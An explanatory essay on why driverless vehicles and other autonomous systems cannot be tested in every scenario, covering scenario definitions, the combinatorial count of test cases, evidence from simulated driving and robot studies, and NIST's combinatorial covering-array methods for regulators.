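# Why an autonomous system cannot be tested in every scenario, and what regulators can do about it

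## What a scenario is, and how machines were approved before autonomy

An autonomous system is a machine, such as a driverless taxi, delivery drone or mobile warehouse robot, that senses its surroundings and chooses its own physical actions without a person directing each one. Before such a machine goes into public use, someone has to judge whether it is safe enough. For road vehicles in Europe and much of Asia, a government authority does this and grants type approval, which is permission given before sale for a vehicle design that meets set rules. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against rules that the regulator writes. In its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, asked the public whether a draft set of test procedures for driverless vehicles was technologically feasible and would bring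 safety benefits.

When a driverless vehicle is ready for sale, an official must decide whether the manufacturer's tests are sufficient. Those tests cannot cover every situation the vehicle will meet. The same is true of ordinary cars, which regulators have approved for decades based on a short list of tests.

### How a fixed list approves an ordinary car

Conventional vehicle rules deal with a car part by part. A 2026 document of the Council of the European Union on amendments to United Nations vehicle regulations has separate entries for door latches and hinges, the steering mechanism, and the brakes of heavy vehicles. Each regulation has its own tests. In a braking test, a driver brakes from a set speed on a surface of known grip, and an engineer measures the stopping distance. In a crash test, a laboratory crashes the car into a barrier at a set speed and measures the forces on the dummies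 inside. If the results are within the limits, the authority approves the design and every vehicle built to it.

This works partly because few conditions matter. How well a brake works depends on speed, load, temperature, grip and little else, so it makes no difference whether the driver is stopping for a cyclist or a red light. Engineers can also reason from hard cases to easy ones. Brakes that stop a loaded car from high speed will generally stop it from a lower speed too, so a few demanding tests cover a wide range of use.

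The results are also repeatable, so one pass is good evidence that the design would pass again. Two laboratories that test the same design should get nearly the same figure, and regulators work to ensure this. For example, the Council of the European Union (2024) listed amendments that include a calibration procedure for the "H-point machine", a device that stands in for a seated occupant, so that it gives consistent results in every regulation that uses it.

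The driver is responsible for everything else. The braking test shows that the car stops when someone presses the pedal, but does not test whether the driver knows when to press it. The state examines that skill separately, in a driving test that lasts well under an hour and samples very few situations. Examiners can accept such a small sample because the candidate is a person with years of practice at seeing and at guessing what other people will do. In *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving*, Mühlenstädt and Bause (2026) report an earlier argument that established test concepts depend on a human who can intervene as a safety backup. A driver could also intervene when carmakers introduced driver-assistance features, whose safety they showed by driving many test kilometres. In *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, Menzel, Bagschik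 and Maurer (2018) judged that proving safety this way would be too expensive at higher levels of automation.

### What changes when the machine drives

A car approaches a junction while a cyclist crosses the road ahead from the right. In an ordinary car the driver sees the cyclist and brakes, but in a driverless car this is done by the automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task within stated conditions. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of such systems in the EU, counts steering, braking, watching the road, planning manoeuvres and signalling as parts of that task. The system must also bring the vehicle to a safe stop by itself if a fault prevents it from driving. Approval of the system therefore has to cover the judgement that the driving licence used to cover.

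That judgement depends on far more conditions than a brake's performance does. The cyclist's speed and angle matter, and so do the height of the sun, the colour of the rider's coat, a van parked at the corner and a second cyclist close behind. These conditions combine in more ways than any test programme could cover. It also becomes unreliable to infer from success in a hard case that the system will handle an easier one. A slow cyclist leaves more time to brake than a fast one, but may wobble, hesitate or stop in the lane, so a system that handles the fast cyclist may still fail with the slow one. In the slide set *Certification of AVs* (automated vehicles), Balcombe (2020) called it "not feasible" to define track tests in regulation for every pairing of driving system and operating conditions. Such rules would also need continuous updating.

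Tests of an autonomous system are also not repeatable. The system acts probabilistically, so the same test, set up in the same way, can end differently. This can happen even if the software contains no deliberate randomness. Sensors are noisy, and two camera images of one junction taken a moment apart never match exactly. The program that interprets the images has usually learned from examples, and its output is an estimate, perhaps an 83% score for "cyclist" and a position that may be half a metre out. A slightly different image can lower the score enough to delay braking by a fraction of a second. In *Defining and Substantiating the Terms Scene, Situation, and Scenario for Automated Driving* (2015), Ulbrich, Menzel and colleagues noted that the perception systems of the time could not reliably tell a statue from a pedestrian standing still.

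Unlike a crash barrier, other road users respond to what the machine does, which adds more variation. A cyclist who sees the car slow down may speed up to clear the junction, or may stop and wave the car through.

A single pass therefore carries much less information. A system that randomly fails to brake in time in one run out of fifty will still pass ten runs in a row about 82% of the time.

For some years European authorities treated automated vehicles as exceptions to the ordinary list. Under European Commission guidelines, a national authority had to send a file explaining why the new technology made the vehicle incompatible with existing requirements and what safety measures were in place. The newer UN rules have moved away from the list. According to a March 2026 session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, Japan's representative said the drafts rely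 less on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria than on audits of the manufacturer, its written safety argument and monitoring after release.

### Describing what the machine must handle

When a list of parts is no longer enough, engineers and regulators need a way to describe traffic. They start by limiting the conditions they have to describe. The manufacturer defines an operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions in which a system is designed to work, such as roads, speeds, weather and hours. One company might choose the streets of a single city, by day and night, without snow. The cyclist at the junction is inside that domain unless it is snowing.

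A *scene* is a snapshot of the car and its surroundings at one instant: the junction, the parked van, the cyclist four metres from the kerb, the car's speed and what its sensors can detect. Ulbrich and colleagues distinguish this from a *situation*, which includes only what matters for the vehicle's next decision. In their example, a cyclist rides towards a junction on a physically separate lane, in the same direction as the car. The cyclist may be irrelevant if the car is going straight on, but is very relevant if the car is about to turn right across the cycle lane, even though the scene is the same.

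A *scenario* describes how a scene develops over time. The Commission's regulation defines it as a sequence or combination of situations used to assess a system's safety. Ulbrich and colleagues define it as a sequence of scenes linked by actions and events. They picture all the possible futures of an opening scene as a tree, with each scenario a single path through it. On one path a cyclist rides straight across, on another the cyclist brakes, and on a third the cyclist falls. A *test case* is a scenario with pass and fail criteria.

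Menzel and colleagues proposed three levels of detail for describing scenarios, and these are now widely used. Their example was a car following a truck round a motorway bend. The table applies the levels to the cyclist, with invented numbers.

| Level | The cyclist at the junction | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Functional scenario | "A cyclist crosses from the right in front of the car at a junction." | Discussion among experts, early search for hazards |
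| Logical scenario | Car at 10 to 60 km/h; cyclist at 5 to 15 km/h; cyclist starts 3 to 15 m to the side of the car's path | Technical requirements |
| Concrete scenario | Car at 40 km/h, 27 m from the crossing point; cyclist at 12 km/h, 8 m to the side of the car's path; dry road, daylight | Running a test |

In the concrete version, the cyclist reaches the car's path after 2.4 seconds, and so does the car if it does not brake. Braking at 6 metres per second squared, the car needs a little over 10 metres to stop. The system therefore has about one and a half seconds to detect the cyclist, predict the collision and get the brakes fully on. If low sun delays detection by a second, the system loses most of that time.

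Only concrete scenarios can be run as tests, and a logical scenario with continuous ranges contains an unlimited number of them. The values in those ranges can also be given probabilities, such as how often cyclists ride at each speed. *Toward a Consistent Taxonomy for Scenario-Based Development and Test Approaches* (2021) describes how engineers can also go from concrete to logical scenarios. They can extract a concrete scenario from a recorded drive and assign it to a logical scenario whose ranges include its values, or create a new logical scenario.

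EU law already contains a requirement that covers a range of speeds. At up to 60 km/h, an automated driving system must avoid hitting an unobstructed cyclist who crosses at up to 15 km/h. If something hides the cyclist, the system must reduce its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h. Each test checks only one combination of speeds within the range.

In *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving*, Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues (2025) point out that the original definition of a "concrete" scenario leaves open whether it fixes only the starting conditions or the whole course of events. If the scenario fixes the cyclist's entire path, the cyclist keeps riding, even if that means hitting the side of a car that has already stopped. If it fixes only the start, the rest depends on the vehicle under test and on a model of how cyclists behave, and two testers with different models will get different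 results from what looks like the same scenario. Neurohr and colleagues call scenarios that fix the full course of events "trajectory-level" and those that fix only the starting conditions "attribute-level".

The EU regulation also sorts scenarios by what makes them difficult. In a *nominal* scenario, the cyclist crosses in plain view and the car gives way. A *critical* scenario involves rare conditions or the system's limitations, such as glare that blinds a camera as the cyclist appears. In a *failure* scenario, a component breaks, such as a sensor that stops working before the car reaches the junction.

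### Simulation, closed track and public road

A manufacturer can run the cyclist scenario in three places. In June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global regulations for driverless systems, which require evidence from all three, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). *Use of scenarios for safety demonstration* (2023), by French transport officials at DGITM, lists an audit of the manufacturer alongside these tests.

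In simulation, the driving software runs against a computer model of the junction. Engineers can vary the cyclist's speed thousands of times overnight without endangering anyone, and they know exactly where everything is, which they never do on a real street. The weakness is that the cyclist, the sunlight and often the sensors are models too. In a simpler kind of simulated test, called *open-loop*, engineers present the planning software with a situation and check its response, but the response doesn't affect what happens next. In a *closed-loop* test, the car's braking alters the next scene. Only a closed-loop test can show what happens when the cyclist reacts to the car, or when a late first response makes the next decision harder.

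On a closed track, the vehicle, its sensors and the weather are real, but a dummy on a moving platform usually takes the cyclist's place. The dummy does not notice the vehicle and change course, as a real cyclist might, and each run takes time to set up, so testers can complete relatively few. Public roads have real cyclists, but testers cannot choose when one will appear and cannot ethically stage a near miss. Dangerous crossings are rare, with long stretches of uneventful driving between them.

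### Finding faults and judging safety

People test for two purposes, and results gathered for one can mislead when used for the other. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) takes this distinction from software engineering. *Debug testing* looks for faults so that engineers can repair them. *Acceptance testing* estimates how safe the finished system is, to support a decision about release. An engineer looking for faults will start with difficult cases, such as low sun and a cyclist who emerges from behind a van. Someone judging safety needs to know how often those cases arise in real use, which is described by the system's operational distribution.

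Suppose that 999 of every 1,000 crossings happen in good light, where the system fails once in a million, and the other happens in blinding sun, where it fails once in a hundred. On the road, the system will fail at about one crossing in 91,000. A test campaign that divides its runs equally between the two conditions will record about one failure in 200. Such a campaign is a sensible way to find the glare problem, but its failure rate reflects the choice of tests and is a poor measure of the risk to cyclists. Likewise, if a vehicle passes every scenario in a catalogue, its failure rate on the road remains unknown until someone works out how the catalogue relates to actual traffic.

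The number of faults repaired is also a poor measure of safety. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems in which more than 60% of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", meaning each would cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. A team could fix hundreds of these but miss one fault that appears every five years, and the risk would barely change. Finding faults and estimating risk do not strictly require different tests, though. Tests drawn at random from ordinary use sometimes improve safety more than cleverly chosen ones, and chosen scenarios can support an estimate of risk if the tester weights them by how often they occur.

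The official with the file of results must decide whether to accept the system. Under the EU regulation, a system poses an "unreasonable risk" if it is more dangerous overall than a manually driven vehicle in comparable service, and the manufacturer must set criteria for judging the risk that remains after testing. The European Commission suggests an indicative limit of one death per ten million hours of operation. The requirement about the cyclist at 15 km/h is much easier to check, but a vehicle could meet it in every track run without anyone learning whether it meets the limit on deaths.

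## How many scenarios there are

The obvious remedy would be to test everything: list every scenario inside the operational design domain, run each one and repair whatever fails. Nobody can do this for a driverless car. The argument runs as follows:

1. Conditions multiply. Each new factor that can vary multiplies the number of combinations.
2. A pass in one combination does not settle what the system will do in another.
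3. Every test takes some time, whether on a computer or on a track.
4. So no tester can run the full set.

It is hard to dispute that the number of scenarios multiplies as conditions are added, or that each test costs money. The claim that passing one test shows little about other scenarios is open to doubt. It is false for brakes, because passing one hard-stop test is good evidence that they will handle nearly all easier stops. If the same were true of driving software, the number of scenarios would hardly matter.

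### Counting the combinations

In the earlier example of the cyclist at the junction, 20 factors might vary, from the cyclist's speed to the grip of the road. If each factor could take only five values, there would be 5^20 combinations, or about 9.5 × 10^13.

If each test takes one second and 10,000 simulators run day and night, the whole set takes about 300 years. Adding one more factor with five values raises that to about 1,500 years. A single crew on a test track, at ten minutes a run, would need about 1.8 billion years to cover the original 20 factors.

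Even with far more computing power, testing every combination soon takes too long as factors are added. A million simulators would finish the 20-factor set in three years, but three more factors would multiply that time by 125, to about 375 years. These times also assume that each test takes only one second. The cyclist in the earlier example takes 2.4 seconds just to reach the car's path, so the simulator would have to run faster than real time.

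Twenty factors is a low number. In *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events*, Koopman and Fratrik (2019) listed the factors they had found relevant to validating an autonomous vehicle, from operating conditions and objects to manoeuvres and fault handling. Their road users and moving objects include funeral processions, farm equipment, draft animals, cargo spilling into traffic and low-flying aircraft. They thought any such list was unlikely to be complete. An incomplete list would be a problem even with unlimited computing power, because a computer would run only the combinations of factors that somebody had thought to list.

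Koopman and Wagner (2016), in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, argued that complete testing is infeasible because a large fleet would need a very low failure rate. If a million vehicles each drive for an hour a day, and the target is one catastrophic computing failure in the whole fleet every 1,000 days, that is one failure per billion hours of driving. Confirming that rate would take at least a billion hours of testing. Koopman and Wagner saw more promise in changing the design, for instance by separating the most complex driving functions from simpler safety functions, so that engineers could apply existing software safety methods.

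### What the count leaves out

The 300-year figure assumes a coarse grid. Five evenly spaced values for a cyclist's speed between 5 and 15 km/h are 2.5 km/h apart. Halving that gap takes nine values, and doing the same for all 20 factors gives 9^20 combinations, about 1.2 × 10^19, which would take the 10,000 simulators about 38 million years. A grid is fine enough if the system's behaviour does not change between neighbouring points, but the tester does not know that before testing. Zhao and colleagues give the arbitrary choice of steps as one reason to distrust measures of coverage, the share of a defined set of conditions that the tests have exercised.

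The grid also represents a scenario as a list of settings, but a scenario unfolds over time. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) divides a scenario into a static part and a dynamic part. The static part is the road layout, the signs and the number of moving objects. Testers can work through the types of layout systematically, but randomly chosen routes cover them poorly because some types are rare. For example, the ten built-in maps of Carla, a widely used driving simulator, contain only two roundabouts. The dynamic part is the sequence of positions and speeds that follows from the starting state. Li and colleagues judge that testing every such sequence is infeasible.

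If a road user has b choices at each of T steps, there are b^T possible histories, so doubling the length of a scenario squares the number. If the cyclist can speed up, hold speed or brake every half second, there are 3^20 histories over ten seconds, about 3.5 billion, with the weather, the road and everything else fixed. Adding a second cyclist with the same choices raises the number to 9^20, about 1.2 × 10^19, which is as large as the finer grid above.

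Most of these histories differ too little to matter, but the order of events sometimes decides the outcome. *LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on simulated robots that handle objects under the control of learned models. Each of 14 models went through 8,000 pairs of runs. One run of each pair went ahead undisturbed. In the other, the robot repeated the same actions until it came close to a chosen object, and then one thing changed. For example, the target moved, the camera shifted or an obstacle appeared. The change cut success rates by between 11.0 and 25.7 percentage points. MolmoAct2, the model with the highest success rate after a change, solved 6,427 of the undisturbed tasks but failed 1,336 of those when something changed midway.

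Zhang and colleagues found that success after a camera shift depended both on how well a model coped with the new view and on what the robot had already done when the view changed. Tests on a grid of fixed camera positions would measure only how well the model copes with each view from the start, so counting camera positions alone would understate the number of scenarios.

Other road users also react to the vehicle, so nobody can list the possible histories in advance. Li and colleagues describe the process as two alternating functions. From the current state of the vehicle and its surroundings, one function gives the vehicle's next state and the other gives the next state of everything else. Each history therefore depends partly on how the system under test behaves. If the vehicle brakes slightly later than it did last month, a cyclist may do something that appeared in none of last month's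 runs. To avoid this, Li and colleagues restrict their tests to situations in which the vehicle must give way, where the other traffic can reasonably keep to a fixed course.

Because of random variation, testers must also repeat each combination. The system described earlier fails to brake in time in one run out of fifty, so a tester must run the same combination 149 times to have a 95% chance of seeing that failure at least once. Repeating every combination on the coarse grid that often increases the testing time from 300 years to about 45,000 years.

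The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver4.0* (2026) notes that long road trials have to be repeated when a system is modified. After a software update, engineers also have to rerun the whole grid of scenarios unless they can show which results the update does not affect. This is hard to show for a learned system, since retraining it on images of glare can also alter how it responds to scenes without glare.

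### Whether a few tests can stand for many

All these figures count every combination as a separate test, but an experienced test engineer would say that few combinations need one. Some are impossible, such as bright sun at midnight. Others give the vehicle nothing difficult to do, and many of the rest pose the same problem in different surroundings. If the engineer could discard 99.9% of the coarse grid, the 10,000 simulators would finish the remainder in under four months.

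Good evidence supports the objection. Li and colleagues analyse a merge in which two vehicles travel at the same speed towards the point where their roads join. They count it as a collision if both vehicles are within 5 metres of that point at once, which can happen only if their starting distances from it differ by 10 metres or less. From every other starting position, a car that ignores the other vehicle will pass the test. Randomly generated traffic contains many of these uninformative passes.

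Failures can be redundant too. Li and colleagues describe 330 scenarios from DoppelTest, a program that generates traffic for testing driving software. Of these, 52 ended in accidents, but only four were distinct. The other 48 repeated those four, differing only in objects that did not affect how the vehicle should drive.

In *Defining Required and Feasible Test Coverage for Scenario-Based Validation*, Amersbach and Winner (2019) accepted that testing every combination was infeasible and tried to work out how many scenarios would be enough. They converted the distance that a statistical road trial would require into a number of scenarios, then compared this with the number that a manufacturer could feasibly simulate. Under their assumptions, the required number was roughly ten times the feasible number.

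A tenfold gap is small compared with the numbers above. More computers could close it, and Amersbach and Winner expected that other ways of reducing the effort could too. But unlike the count of 5^20, their estimate is of how many scenarios would match a long drive, and a set of that size is useful only if its scenarios resemble what vehicles meet on the road. The unsolved problems they listed included the lack of representative scenario catalogues and of good enough simulation models for sensors. This approach makes the number of tests almost manageable, but the difficulty is then to show that the chosen tests represent the ones left out.

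The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association accepts that the combinations of natural phenomena and traffic are "effectively infinite", but maintains that an approach based on physics yields a finite and systematically comprehensive set of scenarios. Its framework sorts disturbances by the part of the driving task they disrupt: perceiving the surroundings, deciding what to do or controlling the vehicle. Rain, for example, weakens sensor signals and reduces the grip of the tyres. An engineer who tests those two effects across their ranges does not need a separate test for every kind of shower. The association checks the traffic scenarios against accident data from Germany, the United States and Japan.

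This is a serious reply to the counting argument, but its success depends on the system under test as well as the physics of the road.

### When one test settles others

Zhao and colleagues point out that scenario-based testing is a form of partition testing, a software engineering method in which the tester divides the possible inputs into groups and tries a few from each. Here the groups are logical scenarios and the tests are concrete ones. A few tests can be enough to assess a whole group if the system behaves similarly throughout it, or if its behaviour changes in a regular way that lets the tester reason from one case to the next.

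Li and colleagues set out what "a regular way" would have to mean for driving software, then checked eight openly available systems in simulation. Four were modular, with separate programs for tasks such as perception and planning. The other four were end-to-end, with a trained model handling most of the path from sensor data to driving. Each system had to merge, change lanes or cross a junction where it did not have priority. Another vehicle approached the conflict point at the speed limit, and a third stood still on the road beyond. The testers varied the difficulty by changing the distances to these two vehicles.

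One condition is *rationality*, which means that a system that passes a hard case also passes every easier one. A case counts as easier if every safe way of handling the hard case would also be safe there. For example, a vehicle that merges safely when the approaching car is 30 metres away should also do so at 40 metres. Five of the eight systems broke this rule. Apollo, a modular system, had unsafe failures of this kind in 3.9% of its lane-change tests. All four end-to-end systems had them in at least one type of manoeuvre, at rates from 1.7% to 7.3%. The other three modular systems had none, which suggests that engineers can achieve rationality for simple conflicts, but testers cannot assume that a given system has it.

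Another condition is *determinacy*. Suppose a car starts braking at 30 metres per second and stops safely before an obstacle. On the way it passes through 27.5 metres per second, at some distance from the obstacle. If the test had begun at that speed and that distance, the car should again stop safely. Braking at a constant rate b has this property. After a distance x, a car that began at speed v has a speed v′ given by

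v′² = v² − 2bx

so the rest of the stop depends only on the present speed and the remaining distance, and the earlier part of the run makes no difference.

Seven of the eight systems lacked determinacy in braking, and all eight lacked it in acceleration. Apollo needed 26 metres more to stop when a test began at 27.5 metres per second than when it reached that speed while slowing from 30. The difference for Autoware, another modular system, was 22 metres. In one test at a junction, the Carla simulator's autopilot accelerated from 5 metres per second and crossed safely ahead of an approaching vehicle. Li and colleagues then started a new test from a moment in the middle of that run, with the car at 6.3 metres per second and the other vehicle 20.75 metres from the conflict point. This time the autopilot accelerated more gently and the vehicles collided.

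Without determinacy, testers can count only the starting point of a successful run as covered, rather than every state the run passed through, as they usually would. Li and colleagues conclude that even a requirement as simple as braking before an obstacle may then take an infinite number of tests.

The last condition is *monotonicity*. For braking, this means that a car that starts faster is still going at least as fast as one that starts slower after any given distance. If the car can stop safely from 60 km/h, it can then also stop safely from any lower speed at the same distance from the obstacle. For acceleration, the corresponding rules let a tester try a few starting speeds and infer the results between them.

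If a system meets all these conditions, it needs far fewer tests. In the merge, four quantities vary: the vehicle's own speed and distance, and the distances of the other two vehicles. The tester can fix the vehicle's distance at its maximum, put the other vehicles at the closest positions that still allow a safe crossing, and step through a short list of speeds. Li and colleagues can also calculate what share of the cases these tests cover. Designers can build the required properties into simple functions like braking, and can sometimes prove formally that they hold. But the method applies to one conflict at a time, described by distances and speeds, and doesn't account for factors such as the sun or the colour of the cyclist's coat.

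Li and colleagues also report that autopilots can behave differently in scenarios that seem equivalent. Some passed a test and then failed it when the testers rotated all the vehicles together on the map, leaving their relative distances and speeds unchanged. In another test, the end-to-end system LMDrive merged ahead of a vehicle 35 metres from the merge point. When the testers added a second vehicle ten metres behind the first, where it should have made no difference, LMDrive stopped and waited for both to pass. Waiting was safe, but a tester who had treated the two cases as the same would have predicted the wrong behaviour. Commercial driverless taxis may well do better than these eight systems, but their manufacturers would have to show that before relying on a small set of tests.

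### Which changes matter to a learned system

With conventional software, engineers can also justify grouping inputs by reading the code and checking that the inputs follow the same path through it. NIST's *Autonomous Systems*, a web page from the US standards agency, explains why this doesn't work for neural networks. Their behaviour depends on connections formed from large volumes of data, rather than on written decisions that an engineer could trace. Testers therefore have to find out by experiment which changes to the input don't affect a learned system's behaviour.

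Experiments on learned robot controllers give some support to each side. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) measured how often its model still succeeded at simulated handling tasks when conditions changed. New lighting lowered the model's success rate by 1.6 percentage points and a new background by 1.1, but moving the camera lowered it by 78.8 points, to 9.8%. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) compared six models and found a similar pattern. Lighting changes had little effect, but on average the models succeeded in only 58% of tasks after camera changes and 60% after changes to the robot. The failure analysis in *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) suggests that camera changes cause failures because the model misjudges where the target object is.

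A tester with these results could reasonably spend few runs on lighting and many on camera position, as the objection to the counting argument recommends. But the same grouping may not hold for another system. Sensor noise reduced the performance of the model in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* by half a percentage point. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, where noise began partway through the task, the success rate of Fast-WAM fell from 43.4% to 0.3%. The two tests differ in more than the model, but a tester who had seen only the first result would not have known to look for the second.

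A tester also cannot safely pick one value to represent each kind of change. Zhang and colleagues used two fixed settings for every type of event. For one of the stronger models, success rates under the two camera-shift settings differed by 35.6 percentage points.

The pattern of these robots' failures is relevant to driverless cars, which also use learned perception, but their failure rates are not, because a vehicle fit for public roads would fail far less often. NIST cites a fatal crash of a car in autonomous mode that involved a rare combination of four factors: a white truck, a brightly lit sky, the truck's height and its angle to the car. A tester could have covered each factor in separate tests without ever running all four together. NIST's remedy is t-way testing, which covers every combination of a few factors at a time instead of every complete scenario.

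The crash also shows that the Japanese carmakers' physical approach needs evidence about the system itself. An engineer can use physics to predict that a pale object against a bright sky will give a camera little contrast, and so that low contrast should be tested, but not to predict whether a trained detector will treat two low-contrast images alike. The association's set of scenarios is finite because it consists of types, but each type contains continuous ranges of distance, speed and light. How many tests a range needs depends on how erratically the system responds within it, and for a learned system the engineer finds that out mainly by running tests.

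## Covering combinations instead of every scenario

t-way testing relies on a guess about how failures arise: a few factors cause each one, and the rest make no difference. If the four factors in the fatal crash that NIST cites are enough to cause the failure, one test that includes all four will find it, whatever values the other factors take. A tester who does not know which four matter can still choose tests so that every combination of any four factors occurs at least once. Engineers call such a set of tests a *covering array*.

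### A covering array to check by hand

Suppose a tester varies three factors in the cyclist scenario, each with two values, which makes eight complete scenarios. The four tests below cover every pair of values. The pattern comes from *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), which uses three on-off switches.

| Test | Sun | Van at the corner | Road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | No | Dry |
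| 2 | High | Yes | Wet |
| 3 | Low | No | Wet |
| 4 | Low | Yes | Dry |

Any two columns of the array contain all four possible pairs of values, once each. If the system fails whenever low sun coincides with a parked van, test 4 will find the fault. If it fails only when the road is also wet, the system will pass all four tests, because none of them combines low sun, a parked van and a wet road.

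The saving here is only half the tests, but it grows quickly as factors and values are added. Bryce, Lei and colleagues (2010), in *Combinatorial Testing*, give the example of an online shop with four factors of three values each, where nine tests cover every pair and testing every combination would take 81. For 20 factors with five values each, the size of the coarse grid in the last section, they report that as few as 45 tests cover every pair.

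So few tests are enough because each one contains many pairs. A test that sets 20 factors contains 190 pairs of values. With five values per factor there are 190 × 25 = 4,750 pairs to cover, so at least 25 tests are necessary. For n factors with v values each, write C(n,t) for the number of ways to choose t factors. There are C(n,t) × v^t combinations to cover and each test contains C(n,t) of them, so the tester needs at least

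C(n,t) × v^t / C(n,t) = v^t

tests. Some overlap is usually unavoidable, so real arrays are larger, and their size grows in proportion to v^t × log n. Because of the logarithm, extra factors cost little: going from 20 factors to 400 roughly doubles the number of tests. Raising t costs much more. With five values, the minimum is 25 tests for pairs, 125 for three-way combinations, 625 for four-way and 15,625 for six-way. At one second per test, a single simulator could run 15,625 tests in under four and a half hours. A crew on a test track, at ten minutes a run, would need 108 days without a break.

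### How many factors a failure needs

The right value of t depends on how many factors real failures involve. NIST began to study this in 1999. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (2004), Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo analysed 329 error reports from a NASA system that stores and processes scientific data, and compared the results with earlier counts for recalled medical devices, the Mozilla web browser and the Apache web server. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei later added figures for network security software. The table gives the percentage of failures that needed no more than the stated number of factors.

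| Software | 1 factor | 2 factors | 3 factors | 4 factors | 5 factors | 6 factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66 | 97 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| NASA system | 68 | 93 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Browser | 29 | 76 | 95 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| Web server | 42 | 70 | 89 | 96 | 96 | 100 |
| Network security | 17 | 62 | 87 | 98 | 100 | 100 |

Testing every pair would have caught nearly all the medical failures, but would have missed 38% of those in the network software. No failure in any row needed more than six factors. Some famous failures needed only one. For example, the first Ariane 5 rocket was lost because its horizontal velocity was higher than Ariane 4's, which made a number conversion in the software fail.

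If no failure needs more than six factors, testing all six-way combinations finds as many failures as testing everything. Chip designers already had a similar shortcut, called "pseudo-exhaustive" testing. An output of a circuit usually depends on only some of the inputs, so they divide the circuit into segments and test each segment exhaustively. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo used the same term for software, where testing is "pseudo-exhaustive" for a further reason. Most real factors are continuous, so the tester has to divide their ranges into classes and test one value from each. NIST's web page *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* now uses "effectively exhaustive" instead, but says there is no guarantee of finding every defect.

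*Pseudo-Exhaustive Testing for Software* (Kuhn and Okun, 2006) describes an experiment in which covering combinations greatly reduced the number of tests but did not guarantee finding every fault. The experiment used part of the software that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Its 12 inputs allowed 230,400 combinations once their ranges were divided into classes, but 10,902 tests were enough to cover every six-way combination. Of the faults that other researchers had planted in copies of the program, 38 were distinct and real. Tests covering every pair caught 20 of them, and tests covering every six-way combination caught 37. The last fault was caught only by a test set covering smaller combinations, in which the test generator had happened to fill in the unspecified values differently.

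Another weakness of the fault counts is that they include only failures that somebody noticed and could explain. Of 342 recalls of software-controlled medical devices, only 109 had enough information to show how many conditions were involved. A failure that needs eight conditions is rare and hard to reproduce, so it is more likely than a simpler one to be among the remaining 233.

### Whether the finding carries over to learned systems

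Kuhn, Kacker and Lei suggest one reason why failures in conventional software involve so few factors. In 7,685 decisions from aircraft programs, 74% depended on a single variable and 99.8% on six or fewer. A program that makes such simple decisions has few places where a fault could depend on seven factors. A neural network has no written decisions of this kind, so the explanation does not apply to it, although its failures might still involve few factors. A detector's mistake may involve thousands of pixels and still depend on a few things a person could name, such as a pale truck and a bright sky.

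NIST calls the assurance of autonomous systems with neural networks an unsolved problem. The same NIST page recommends covering all five-way to seven-way combinations for "high assurance", but it relies on a general finding from NIST's studies of conventional software, that most failures come from a few interacting factors. *TestifAI* (2026), a paper on testing deep learning systems, more cautiously describes this idea as an assumption of the method.

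Direct evidence from driving is limited but favourable. In a 2023 comparison by Klück and colleagues, which NIST summarises, three-way tests found every type of fault under study in simulated driving, while random testing and search-based testing (in which a program looks for increasingly dangerous cases) did not do so in every experiment. Birkemeyer and colleagues found in 2022 that covering interactions greatly reduced the number of tests for driver-assistance systems while still catching planted faults. These results fit NIST's finding, but planted faults may be easier to trigger than those that arise from training. A large count of diagnosed failures in learned driving systems, sorted by the number of factors involved as in the table above, would settle whether the finding holds for those systems.

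A covering array may also include a dangerous combination only once, a problem that covering more factors per combination cannot solve. The system described earlier, which brakes too late in one run out of fifty, will pass that single test 98% of the time. Such a failure calls for 149 runs of each test, which raises the total from 15,625 to about 2.3 million.

Chance also makes diagnosis harder. When a test fails, engineers usually look for the cause by ruling out every combination that also occurs in a passing test. They need a way to narrow the list because a failing test with 20 factors contains 4,845 four-way combinations. But if the system sometimes passes by chance with the dangerous combination present, they will rule out the real cause.

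Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo warned that their approach might work less well for real-time software and for software whose behaviour depends on sequences of events. Driving software is both, and an array may specify a van, a wet road and a slow cyclist without specifying whether the cyclist hesitates before or after the car begins to brake. Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles*, point to recent studies in which tests of one autonomous vehicle at a time missed critical behaviour that arose when several met. Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues (2019), in *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components*, note that testers typically combine covering arrays with random tests, because a fault may depend on more than t factors.

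### How a coverage score depends on definitions

Testers can also score tests that were not designed as an array, such as recorded drives in which they could not control the weather. NIST's *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* (2012) describes how to calculate the share of all t-way combinations that a set of tests contains. If the tester deletes test 4 from the small array above, the remaining three tests still contain every single value, so one-way coverage is 100%. They contain nine of the 12 pairs, so two-way coverage is 75%, and three of the eight complete scenarios, or 38%.

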